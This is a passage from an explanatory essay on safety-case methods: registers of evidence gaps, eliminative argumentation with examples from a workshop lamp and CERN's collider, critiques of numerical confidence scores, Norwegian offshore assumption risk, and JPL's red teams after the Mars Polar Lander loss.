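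Passing all 500 tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. Software that failed to send the signal 0.6 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the pressure reaches 10 bar 5,000 times a year, such software would fail 30 times a year. This calculation also assumes that the tests vary as real use does. Running the program again on the same readings will mostly produce the same answer.

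A register of the other gaps might look like this.

| Where the gap is | What the assessors do not know | Counter-evidence it could be hiding | Test or inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the software does when power returns after a cut. The claim's authors did not consider restarts. | On start-up, the software runs the compressor for a 30-second self-check, whatever the pressure. | Cut the power at 9.9 bar, restore it and watch the compressor. |
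| Context | Whether the tank has any other source of air. | At busy times the fitters connect a bigger, hired compressor, which the software cannot stop. | Ask the fitters and look through the hire invoices. |
| Evidence | Which version of the software the supplier tested. | The installed version is newer and has a fault that the tested one did not. | Compare the version number on the controller with the supplier's test records. |
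| Evidence | How the software handles a bad reading. Every simulated reading was clean. | If the sensor cable comes loose at 9.8 bar, the software goes on assuming 9.8 bar and never stops the compressor. | Unplug the sensor at 9.8 bar on a test bench. |

A red team should first ask the fitters about hired compressors, which takes only one conversation. If the software has a fault, the relief valve should still protect the tank. But a hired compressor could defeat both protections, because the software cannot stop it and the bench tests showed only that the valve releases air faster than the workshop's own compressor supplies it. The team should check the software's version number next, because this takes minutes and the team would waste its bench tests if it ran them on software that is not in the controller.

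If the fitters say they hired a compressor last August, the gap becomes counter-evidence and the owner has to make a change, perhaps fitting a larger relief valve. If they say they have never hired one, the gap narrows but remains, since somebody might hire one next year. The owner could then lock the spare inlet and record why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

The small number of tests is a gap that the owner might justify leaving open. Suppose the owner wants the pressure to exceed 12 bar no more than once in a thousand years. The relief path fails about 6 times in a hundred when the shut-off valve is sometimes closed, so on 300 of the 5,000 stops each year only the software can keep the pressure within the limit. The software can therefore fail no more than once in 300,000 stops. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the supplier would need about three times as many tests, or 900,000,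 without a failure, which would take more than three months at ten seconds each.

Instead, the owner could put the old pressure switch back, wired so that either the switch or the software can stop the compressor. That might take an afternoon, and the safety case would then depend much less on the software. Menon and colleagues allow for this kind of solution. A project that cannot close a deficit may go ahead if people manage the risk elsewhere in the system and those responsible for the whole system approve.

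### Why a written gap helps a critic

"We know of no problem with sensor faults" can mean that engineers disconnected cables for a week and the software still worked correctly, or that nobody tested it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the software mishandles a loose cable, and a bench test would catch the fault nine times out of ten. The chance falls to about one in ninety if the test finds nothing, but stays at one in ten if nobody runs it. A reader of the safety case cannot tell which figure applies unless it records whether anyone looked for the fault.

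Menon and colleagues therefore want suppliers to present evidence that they searched for counter-evidence, and to assess the effect of any they found. In their view, counter-evidence might exist wherever there is a deficit, because the missing information could be unfavourable. They also observe that every software safety argument contains uncertainties, which people often leave implicit.

With a register, a red team could start testing recorded gaps on the first morning, for example by unplugging the sensor, instead of spending much of a two-week exercise working out what the authors had and had not checked. Recording a gap also makes a finding about it harder to dismiss, because the authors have already admitted that they did not know the answer.

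### Gaps nobody thought of, and registers nobody reads

People can record only the gaps they know about, and the most dangerous ones may be those that nobody has thought of. The York method partly addresses this, because going through an argument step by step can reveal some of them. For example, the supplier of the controller may never have worried about software versions until somebody asked for the version number. Problems on similar projects can also suggest gaps to record.

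But because the search follows the argument, it can easily miss a hazard that the argument leaves out, such as the fuel route that the Nimrod analysts overlooked. Menon and colleagues say that a deficit can cast doubt on whether the hazard identification is complete, but a critic cannot test an entry that reads "we may have missed some hazards". A long register can also mislead a red team by drawing its attention to the listed gaps, so the team would do well to inspect the system before reading the register.

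Registers could turn into paperwork, which is a fair worry given the Nimrod's list of open hazards. The York guidance tries to prevent this by linking deficits to management decisions. When a deficit remains unjustified, managers can order more safety work, repeat earlier steps or move the project into a "containment" phase, where they may end it. They cannot accept the software until they have judged the safety argument acceptable. The project must also record who took part in each decision.

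However, development can continue with an open deficit if the developers think planned work will probably justify it later, so a deficit can stay open for years. Similarly, under Issue 8, a supplier could give a stock phrase as its reason for operating without full evidence. A register is useful only if it is read by someone who can reject a bad justification, and the independent auditor can advise against one but cannot block it.

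There is little evidence on how well the method works. Menon and colleagues give advice but report no trial of it. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), good guidance on software under Defence Standard 00-56 had "proved elusive" despite several attempts. The MOD therefore decided to bring back a separate software standard, 00-55, which it had declared obsolete in 2005. It wanted clarity and consistency when buying software, so the decision does not show that recording gaps had failed. But 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards while obsolete, so many engineers probably still wanted more specific instructions than 00-56 gave.

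## Eliminative argumentation: building a case from recorded doubts

The York researchers have engineers look for gaps in a safety argument as they build it. In eliminative argumentation, engineers go further and make the doubts part of the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein introduced the principle in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) and explained it a year later in *Eliminative Induction*. They hold that people may be confident in a claim only to the extent that they have removed the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test matters only if it removes a particular doubt. The idea goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, and the method was first called "eliminative induction".

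### A lamp over an exit

Suppose the workshop with the air tank has a battery-powered lamp over its exit. The claim is "If the mains power fails, the lamp will light for an hour." An analyst asks what would make this false and writes down each doubt as a sentence beginning with "unless". She looks for evidence that would remove each doubt, then asks how that evidence could be wrong or insufficient. She also questions the inference from "the bulb works and the battery lasts" to "the lamp will light", which fails if the lamp has some other fault.

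| Reason to doubt the claim | Evidence against the doubt | Doubt about the evidence | Is the doubt gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the bulb has burned out | On Monday a fitter switched off the mains for 30 seconds, and the lamp lit. | But he tested a different lamp. | Yes. His log gives this lamp's serial number. |
| | | Unless the bulb has burned out since Monday. | Yes. The lamp has been off since then. |
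| Unless the battery runs down within the hour | The battery meter shows a full charge. | But the meter reads too high. | Yes. A second meter agrees. |
| | | Unless the battery is so old that a full charge no longer lasts an hour. | No. Nobody knows how old it is. |
| Unless the lamp has some other fault | An electrician compared the wiring with the diagram and found no fault. | But the diagram is out of date. | Yes. She traced every wire by hand. |

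The analyst could continue by asking why anyone should trust the second meter. Goodenough and his colleagues admit that people can always find another doubt, and that this disturbs most newcomers to the method. In practice, analysts stop when they think no further doubt is credible. A red team might do well to start at these stopping points, because they depend on the analysts' own judgement.

### What "four out of five" means

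In the lamp example, the analyst has removed four of five doubts, which Goodenough and colleagues write as 4|5 and call a "Baconian probability". They count only the most specific doubts, since removing these also removes the broader ones. In their own example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. The score is 4|6 because the people who tried the keypad may have differed from its real users and may have used it in unusual conditions.

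A score of 4|5 means that four of the five recorded doubts about the lamp have been eliminated. Goodenough and his colleagues say the score is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true, so it does not give the lamp an 80 per cent chance of working. If a colleague points out that the lamp might overheat and cut out after forty minutes, the score becomes 4|6, although the lamp is the same and its owner now knows more about it. An analyst who raises only easy doubts can get 5|5. The researchers are much more interested in the remaining doubts than in the total, because people can then decide which ones deserve more work. Here the owner could test the lamp by switching off the mains for an hour.

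In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016), NASA researcher Patrick Graydon objects to how safety researchers have borrowed the term "Baconian probability". Graydon traces it to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who put the tests for a hypothesis in a fixed order, starting with the one most likely to prove it wrong. Each test also repeats the conditions of all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the third of five tests scores 3|5 and has better support than one that scores 2|5, but the scores don't show how much better.

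The doubts about the lamp have no such order, so a score of 4|5 could mean that any one of the five is open, and an old battery is much more worrying than an unreliable meter. Cohen had considered counting the tests a hypothesis passed, but rejected this partly because some tests are more revealing than others. Graydon wants a different name for the safety researchers' count, and careful study of whether it is valid. This is a good objection to the score, but it does not make the list of doubts less useful.

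### The safety argument for CERN's collider

Companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, so most published examples are small and invented, like the lamp. An exception is the argument for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Each beam has about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam could badly damage the machine. The protection system includes about 4,000 monitors along the ring and is meant to divert both beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds of a failure.

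*Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) first described the argument, and *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) later tried to measure what it had achieved. A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety company, wrote the argument from public documents in about three months, or 91.9 working days. The collider was already running. The later paper counts 506 nodes, the boxes in the diagram of the argument, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 pieces of evidence, but only one assumption. That seems very few for such a complicated machine, and some of the claims probably contain other assumptions.

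One claim is that the system will take less than 100 microseconds to pass on a request to dump the beams. It normally does this by cutting off a "beam permit" signal. One defeater is that damage to the signal's cables might block the request. The engineers removed this doubt by citing the design, in which a damaged cable carries no signal, so the equipment dumps the beams anyway.

Another claim is that the absorbers can safely take the beam's heat. This is true of a normal beam, but the absorbers do not control how densely the particles are packed. The engineers removed this doubt with evidence about the monitors, which a colleague was covering in another part of the argument. They found six such links between parts of the argument, all beneath defeaters. This is some evidence that writing down doubts helps people notice dependencies between subsystems that FMEA can miss.

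#### What CERN's reviewers changed

Three senior CERN engineers then checked the argument and could edit it themselves. They made 20 comments, turned three claims into defeaters and added a defeater that the monitoring system might process the beam's energy incorrectly. They also marked a doubt about a sudden loss of power to the dumping system as needing more work. Viger and colleagues do not report any changes to the collider.

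Before the review, the case listed nine doubts as residual risks, meaning that no mitigation had been found, and six more as unexplored in the documents. CERN's engineers could explain how the system dealt with two of the nine and three of the six, which left ten. The engineers already knew about 94 of the other doubts, which is expected because CERN staff had largely written the documents.

Millet and colleagues write that the ten remaining doubts, or defeaters, expose unmitigated risks in the protection system. The later paper says only that CERN's experts confirmed the ten as relevant and that the public documents did not cover them in detail. The later wording seems safer, since a risk can be missing from public documents and still be under control.

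Viger and colleagues also calculate that the case's authors found 94 per cent of the relevant doubts, or 102 out of 108. The six they missed are only those that three reviewers noticed, so nobody knows the true total. The reviewers worked for CERN and are among the paper's authors, so they were not fully independent. Still, the study shows that outsiders could find real doubts from documents alone, at a tiny cost compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system.

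Some of the same engineers and CERN staff used the argument to choose measurements that might give early warning of trouble (Rees, Casey and colleagues, 2023, *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)*). CERN replied that it was already tracking these measurements.

The software company BlackBerry QNX uses eliminative argumentation to take advantage of confirmation bias. According to its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the company asks the engineer who writes a safety case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that the bias leads the engineer to look for flaws. This directly answers Leveson's complaint about safety cases. However, the account is the company's own, and an engineer with a deadline may still argue the opposing side half-heartedly.

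### Lists of doubts to start from

Analysts who start from scratch tend to think of doubts they have met before. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects defeaters from published safety arguments. The researchers searched papers from 2004 to 2024, but many gave only part of a safety case and mentioned no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two researchers independently sorted the defeaters into types, and the team then agreed on seven categories.

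| Category | What is wrong | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning is faulty. | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air. |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those the argument expects. | Strong wind drains the battery sooner than planned. |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete. | The tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulence. |
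| Requirements engineering | A requirement is missing, wrong, unclear or out of date. | Nobody required the self-check to cover the radio. |
| Structural | The design has a built-in weakness. | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no spare. |
| Adversarial | Somebody causes harm on purpose. | An attacker jams the radio link. |
| Uncertainty | People lack knowledge, or the world varies at random. | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle. |

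The categories overlap. Turbulence appears under two of them, and a missing spare transmitter could also be a missing requirement. The last category includes "unknown unknowns". The example given, an unforeseen phenomenon that confuses the obstacle detector, gives a red team nothing to test. Gohar and colleagues admit that their sample is small and that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new doubts. They have not yet tested the list with users. The list is probably most useful near the end of a review, when the analyst has written down her own doubts and wants to know which kinds she has left out.

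A template attaches likely doubts to particular claims before anyone has begun the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, to use with autonomous systems that include machine learning. The one for hazard analysis contains claims about what goes into the analysis, such as suitable risk criteria and a suitable process, and about what comes out, such as that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios and all possible ways to control them. It also includes a table of defeaters to these claims. The user answers each defeater that applies, adding claims and evidence to the safety case.

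For the air tank, a defeater to "the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios" might be "Unless nobody asked the fitters." The workshop's owner could remove it by showing who attended the HAZOP meetings. Asking a similar question about flight engineers might have led someone to correct the Nimrod safety case's statement about the cross-feed duct. A list like this is especially useful for hazard analysis, because a critic who reads only the claims will not notice a missing hazard. However, users may treat the list as complete. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding and suggest also building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false.

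### Assurance 2.0 and doubts that remain

In Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, an open doubt prevents assessors from scoring their confidence at all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the process in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assessors first check that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Any condition that this step depends on goes into a separate "sideclaim", such as "the lamp has no other fault" in the lamp example. Next, the assessors try to defeat the argument. They may put a number on their confidence only after they have dealt with every defeater.

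An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above it, unsupported. The lamp's owner would therefore have no case until someone addressed the doubt about the battery. He could test the battery for an hour or replace it. He could also record the doubt as "residual" if he could show that the risk was negligible, for example because a second lamp hung beside the first.

The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. This falls short of certainty, because a good battery can fail by chance and evidence that looks conclusive may not be. The standard also depends heavily on what the assessors find credible. The people responsible for the Nimrod might sincerely have said that nothing credible could change their minds. It therefore matters who looks for the defeaters, including when assessors apply Assurance 2.0 to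 an AI model, as they have with one from Google DeepMind.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Other researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a safety case. An assessor estimates how good each piece of evidence is, and the formula combines these estimates into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and looked for absurd results, which they found for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that they could not usefully adapt.

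In one case, a system has 21 hazards, and there is good evidence that engineers have dealt with them. The formula gives the safety claim a support rating of 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then make the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, but the rating falls only to 0.77, which still counts as acceptable, because the other evidence offsets the bad result. If the analysts now describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the rating drops to 0.08, although the system and the evidence have not changed.

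With another method, 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards is complete gives about 89 per cent confidence that the system is safe. If confidence in the list falls to 0.1 per cent, the result is still 86 per cent. A third method rates a hazard log by asking, among other things, whether a different person checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two incompetent engineers who check each other's work can get top marks, because the information counts even if it shows that they are incompetent.

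Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, found little evidence in favour of the methods. The inventors of one method had tried it with 31 master's students. The inventors of another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom thought it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also worry that an exact-looking number will persuade people more than it should.

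Bloomfield and Rushby accept some of this. They had earlier recommended multiplying the confidence in the smaller claims or adding up the doubts. With 20 independent claims at 95 per cent each, multiplying gives about 36 per cent for the claim above them. Adding 20 doubts of 5 per cent gives 100 per cent doubt, which leaves no confidence. They no longer recommend either formula for general use. Their new method depends on how the claims are related. For example, two different kinds of evidence for the same thing can raise confidence, while claims about separate parts of a system contribute to a weighted average.

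They concede that this method, too, is not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They reply that this situation should not arise, because assessors would already have rejected an argument containing a claim they did not believe. They also multiply by the confidence in the sideclaim. In the hazard list example, 90 per cent confidence that engineers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85 per cent confidence that the list is complete give 76.5 per cent. If confidence in the list fell to 0.1 per cent, the result would be below 0.1 per cent, which is much more sensible than 86 per cent.

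They call the problem of splitting or merging hazards contrived. The average of two confidence levels, 95 and 50 per cent, is 72.5, but it rises to 90.9 if an analyst splits the stronger claim into ten parts and gives each part 95. They argue that someone who divides a set of tests into ten should have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

These replies deal with the arithmetic fairly well, but they rely mostly on the assessors, who must reject a false claim before calculating anything and lower their estimates sensibly when they split a claim. If the assessors are too optimistic, the formula will not correct their estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat the number as a supplement to logic and defeaters, useful for comparing arguments or deciding where to spend money on more evidence.

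Graydon and Holloway suggest ways to test a scoring method. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and for different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Systems with high scores should also have fewer accidents. The accident comparison would be the most convincing, but accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so researchers would have trouble collecting enough data.

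## Norwegian offshore industry: testing the assumptions behind risk figures

Offshore oil and gas companies have long used numbers to decide whether a platform is safe enough. Analysts estimate the probability of, say, a large gas leak in the coming year and compare it with the highest probability considered acceptable. The estimate depends on assumptions, for example that the crew will follow a certain procedure, and a manager who sees only the final figure may never learn of them.

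Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, wanted the industry to pay more attention to what its analysts did not know. In February 2014 he chaired a meeting in Stavanger for more than 100 people, mainly from oil companies and universities. *Black Swan workshop 20 February 2014* (2014) is a participant's account of it. On 1 January 2015 the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), which regulates the industry, changed its definition of risk from a combination of probability and consequences to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". The change imposed no new requirements, but the PSA hoped it would discourage companies from basing important decisions on weak foundations.

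The industry's own guidance is the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor. *Black Swans* reviews major accidents, including the Piper Alpha fire and the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, and asks analysts to report how good their knowledge is as well as how probable they think an accident is. It uses "black swan" to mean a surprising event with serious consequences. Europeans believed that all swans were white until a Dutch traveller saw black ones in Australia, where local people already knew of them.

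### Three kinds of surprise

Aven classifies surprises by who knew about them beforehand.

Some events are unknown to everyone. Until about 1960, scientists accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments seemed to confirm this, but they used too little gas, and later trials with more gas showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode outdoors. This matters offshore because many platforms have process areas open to the wind. A speaker from ConocoPhillips gave the Stavanger meeting another possible example. Engineers chose the height of their platforms in the 1970s and discovered some years later that the seabed was sinking, and the platforms with it.

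Other events are known to somebody, but not to the analysts. In 2012, people on the Ula platform noticed water seeping from a valve, assessed the risk and decided that the valve could wait for a later maintenance shutdown. The water, which had come up with the oil, was rich in chloride and about 120°C. It corroded the bolts holding the valve together until they broke, and oil and gas leaked out. Specialists in the company knew this type of corrosion well, and it had earlier broken two of four bolts in another case on the same platform. The people who assessed the valve did not know this, and the company's technical authority for materials took no part in the assessment.

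Finally, analysts may know about an event but judge it too unlikely to matter. Before the Piper Alpha disaster, consultants told the platform's operator that a prolonged fire fed by high-pressure gas would be very destructive. People at a later meeting dismissed such a fire as too unlikely. Small probabilities also add up across an industry. If an event has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening on one installation, it has about a one-in-100 chance of happening on at least one of 100 installations.

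Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would reserve "black swan" for events unknown to everyone, and consider Aven's wider definition counterproductive for managing risk. The Ula leak suggests one reason to agree. The analysts could have learned of the danger by asking a colleague, but calling the leak a black swan makes it sound like bad luck. The association itself insists that calling an accident unthinkable is no excuse for doing nothing about it.

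### Aven's die game

Aven, in *Risk Management*, uses a simple game to show how a risk figure depends on an assumption. John offers a player a roll of a die. The player wins 6 if it shows one to five and loses 24 if it shows a six. If the die is fair, the player's expected gain per roll is

(5/6 × 6) − (1/6 × 24) = 5 − 4 = 1.

The game looks worth playing because the player has assumed that the die is fair. If a six has probability *p*, the expected gain per roll is 6(1 − *p*) − 24*p*, or 6 − 30*p*, so the player loses money on average when *p* is above 0.2. At 0.25, the average loss is 1.5 per roll. A fair die gives a six with probability 0.167, so a fairly small bias makes the game unfavourable.

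Rolling the die a few times will not show whether it is fair. In 100 rolls, a fair die gives about 17 sixes and a die at the break-even point gives about 20, but luck alone often shifts the count by 4 in either direction. The player might do better to ask why John is offering a game he should expect to lose.

The association treats a probability as a degree of belief that depends on what the analyst knows. A player who has examined the die carefully and one who has never seen it may both say "one in six", so a reader needs to know what the number is based on.

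### How one assumption changes a risk figure

In May 2012, workers on the Heimdal platform were about to release gas to the flare, where the platform burns off unwanted gas. They assumed that the last valve before the flare was open, but it was shut. The gas was at 129 bar, and the pipe leading to the shut valve had a design pressure of 16 bar. An estimated 3,500 kilograms of hydrocarbons leaked.

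Suppose that, for a similar platform, analysts report a 0.0001 probability of serious harm in a year, assuming that the crew always checks the last valve. Suppose also that the probability is 0.02 if this assumption is false, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that it is false. The total probability is

(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

This is eleven times the reported figure, and more than 90 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the crew does not always check. Halving the 0.0001 by improving the platform's fire protection would hardly change the total, but halving the chance that the assumption is false, perhaps by fitting a lock that keeps the valve open, would reduce it to about 0.0006.

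If the limit were 0.001, the reported figure would appear to meet it by a factor of ten, even though the total exceeds it. The association criticises companies for comparing figures with limits mechanically, and proposes a rule that also accounts for how strong the analysts' knowledge is.

| Calculated probability | Strong knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | Accept | Accept | Give the figure little weight |
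| Below the limit by a moderate or narrow margin | Accept | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| Above the limit | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |

Aven considers knowledge strong when the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and understand the phenomena well, and someone has thoroughly examined the basis for the knowledge. These criteria would probably have helped with the Ula valve, if the analysts had realised how little they knew about its bolts. They would have been less useful for gas explosions before 1960, because experts agreed and had experiments to support their view.

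### Looking for assumptions that could fail

Aven calls the risk that an assumption is wrong "assumption deviation risk". The association's 13-question checklist begins with this risk. Analysts should list their assumptions, assess what would happen if one or several were wrong, and try to reduce the largest risks. A critic can start from the list of assumptions, as from a register of information gaps.

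In *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, Khorsandi and Aven (2017) start from the safety objectives instead. They ask how wrong an assumption would have to be before the platform failed to meet an objective, how likely this is, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. They illustrate the method on an offshore installation, with assumptions about its structure and operation, its safety barriers and the consequences of an accident.

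At the Stavanger meeting, Aven also recommended red teaming and "challenge analysis", in which people look for arguments that an event will occur. The checklist covers whether analysts have used outside experts to find gaps in their knowledge, learn what others already know and re-examine events that they dismissed as too unlikely. On Piper Alpha, such a critic could have collected the evidence for a long gas fire and required the meeting to respond to it. However, the checklist does not specify who chooses the critics, which records they may see or who has to act on their findings, so a company could satisfy it by inviting a friendly colleague.

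In anticipatory failure determination, analysts deliberately invent failures. The method is based on the "theory of inventive problem solving", a Russian method for engineers. The master's thesis *Strengths and weaknesses of anticipatory failure determination* (2014) distinguishes between using it to find the causes of a past failure and using it to predict failures that have not yet happened. To predict failures, analysts ask how they could cause one, rather than whether it is likely.

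On Heimdal, an analyst could have asked, "How would we burst the pipe to the flare?" The analyst would look for the weakest stretch of pipe, see that its design pressure was 16 bar, and look for a way to get gas at 129 bar into it. Shutting the last valve and opening the others would do it. An FMEA could easily miss this because no valve has to fail. A HAZOP might have found it, and the accident investigators thought so too. The sequence is easier to work out after the accident than it would have been before.

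### A trial on a nuclear plant's flood model

In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues applied a version of Khorsandi and Aven's method to a model of flood risk at a nuclear power plant. The French electricity company EDF had built the model, and its experts estimated how likely each of ten assumptions was to be wrong, and by how much. The researchers then calculated how large the model's error could be before the risk passed a safety limit.

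One assumption was that people can calculate the probability of extreme floods by extrapolating from observed river flows. The experts thought there was a 50 per cent chance that this was wrong, and that the true value could be 50 per cent higher. An error of 24 per cent would have been enough to exceed the limit, so the researchers rated this assumption very critical. They gave three others the same rating. They rated four deliberately cautious assumptions, based on weak knowledge, as less critical and considered the remaining two safe to rely on.

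These ratings are weak evidence about the plant itself, because the researchers chose the safety limit for illustration. One rating is also puzzling, because the model assumes that a flood is certain to cause clogging, but the score recorded for this assumption is based on a true probability 90 per cent higher, which is impossible. The researchers changed one assumption at a time, although the association's checklist includes combinations, and they left out assumptions about the structure of the model. The method is still useful for choosing what to investigate first, which here would be the flood statistics.

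### What changed in the industry

The main Norwegian standard for risk assessment on oil and gas installations is NORSOK Z-013. Its 2010 version gave little attention to uncertainty. *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) reports that the new version requires analysts to assess how critical their assumptions are. Under the standard's proposed method, analysts consider how strongly an assumption affects the result, how likely it is to be wrong and how good the knowledge behind it is.

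The new standard also lets analysts use simpler methods when an installation resembles existing ones with a proven design. They have to check that it falls within a "validity envelope", a set of conditions on features such as size and ventilation. This saves work but introduces a large assumption, that the new installation is similar enough to the old ones. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues found very little scientific guidance on making such comparisons.

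It is less clear how much analysts have changed their practice. For *An uncertain risk concept?* (2023), Standal, Holen and colleagues interviewed 12 risk professionals at four Norwegian oil and gas companies about the regulator's new definition of risk. Most saw little practical change, and one called the focus on uncertainty an "academic issue that doesn't concern me". But some said they could now discuss uncertainty with decision-makers without seeming vague or indecisive. One risk manager recalled having to search reports for their assumptions, and thought analysts had become more open about them.

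Another interview study, *Risk in transit* (2023), found some direct effects on analysts' tools. It also found that companies understood uncertainty in different ways, which made it harder for the regulator to audit them consistently. Both studies came out before the 2024 standard, and Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues would like someone to study how that standard affects practice.

### Where to stop, and how to check the results

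Khorsandi and Aven acknowledge that their approach is difficult to apply because there are many assumptions and each can be wrong in many ways. Ten assumptions can be wrong in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (Flage and Askeland, 2020) adds that even when analysts state no assumptions, a probability can depend on tacit ones, such as a belief about how a system works. Analysts therefore can't be certain that any list of assumptions is complete.

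Combinations of failures are important because major accidents often involve several at once. On Deepwater Horizon, people misjudged the results of a pressure test and missed signs that fluid was entering the well. Equipment then failed to divert the gas, and a valve meant to cut the pipe and seal the well did not seal it. The association thinks risk analysts would normally have dismissed such a combination as too improbable, if they had noticed it at all. Working backwards from an assumed accident, as in anticipatory failure determination, limits the search somewhat, but analysts still have to decide when to stop.

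More thorough methods also cost more and can be harder to understand. At the Stavanger meeting, Kjell Sandve of ConocoPhillips asked the researchers to make tools simpler rather than more complex. A colleague wanted to replace calculations that "no one" understands with broad discussions of possible scenarios.

The answers are also hard to verify. In the platform example, the 5 per cent chance that the assumption is false was itself a judgement. At 1 per cent, the total would be three times the reported figure, and at 20 per cent it would be 41 times that figure. Such a calculation is better for showing which assumption to check than for producing a new risk figure to compare with a limit.

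The association mostly illustrates its advice with past accidents and near misses, and it admits that hindsight makes the missing analysis easy to see. A fairer test would give analysts a design with faults known only to the organisers, and count how many the analysts found with and without these methods.

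## Mars Polar Lander, Genesis and Phoenix: red teams and inherited designs

A crash on landing can reveal a fault that reviewers of a spacecraft's design missed. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed three missions that reused parts of older designs, which engineers call "heritage", and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft for each. Mars Polar Lander failed in 1999 and the Genesis capsule crashed in 2004, but Phoenix landed safely on Mars in 2008. The three projects differed in how much they trusted the designs they reused.

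### Mars Polar Lander: a false signal of touchdown

Mars Polar Lander cost about half as much as Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander that was already cheap. On 3 December 1999 it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere and stopped transmitting, as planned, but controllers never regained contact.

According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the lander was most probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The lander was supposed to descend on a parachute, lower its legs, drop the parachute and fire its engines until sensors detected the ground. According to Windows to the Universe's *NASA Needs to Change Mars Program* (2000), the computer mistook the lowering of the legs for touchdown. The legs came down before the engines started, so the software must have stored the false signal and acted on it later. Route Fifty's *Line of missing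 code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes this partly to missing code. The engines probably stopped about 130 feet up, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

Investigators had no data from the descent because the project had saved money by not having the lander transmit any. They could not rule out other causes, such as rough ground or a loss of control, but had "little doubt" about the engines.

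Engineers had never tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. They also missed a late chance to catch the fault. After losing Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree for the landing. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin satisfied the experts by describing how it had designed and tested the software, but the software did not work as described.

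The hazard analysis had therefore succeeded in putting the doubt on record. The experts dismissed it because of the builder's own account, without considering that the account might be wrong. The lander was already on its way to Mars, but engineers could still have run the software on the ground to check.

JPL also appointed a red team that autumn. It tracked unfinished work, checked whether the project had carried out the recommendations that followed the orbiter's loss, and reviewed the experts' work. It presented its final report on 23 November. The experts' final report is dated eight days later, so the red team presumably reviewed an unfinished version. Most of its job was to check that people had dealt with known problems, which is closer to auditing than to looking for new ones.

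The project's ordinary design reviews had a similar weakness. Reviewers mostly raised the right concerns, but project managers usually approved Lockheed Martin's answers without asking an independent expert. The project's flight system manager chaired all the subsystem reviews. JPL recommended that outsiders chair them and that anyone who raises a concern should see the answer, but not be able to veto it.

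### How JPL's later red team worked

After the second Mars failure, NASA and JPL leaders had the laboratory's Systems Management Office set up a red team to judge whether Genesis was ready for launch. According to a NASA article on independent review (2013), JPL revamped its internal reviews in this period to catch the kinds of flaws that caused the two Mars losses. The article quotes former NASA administrator Mike Griffin as saying, "You cannot grade your own homework."

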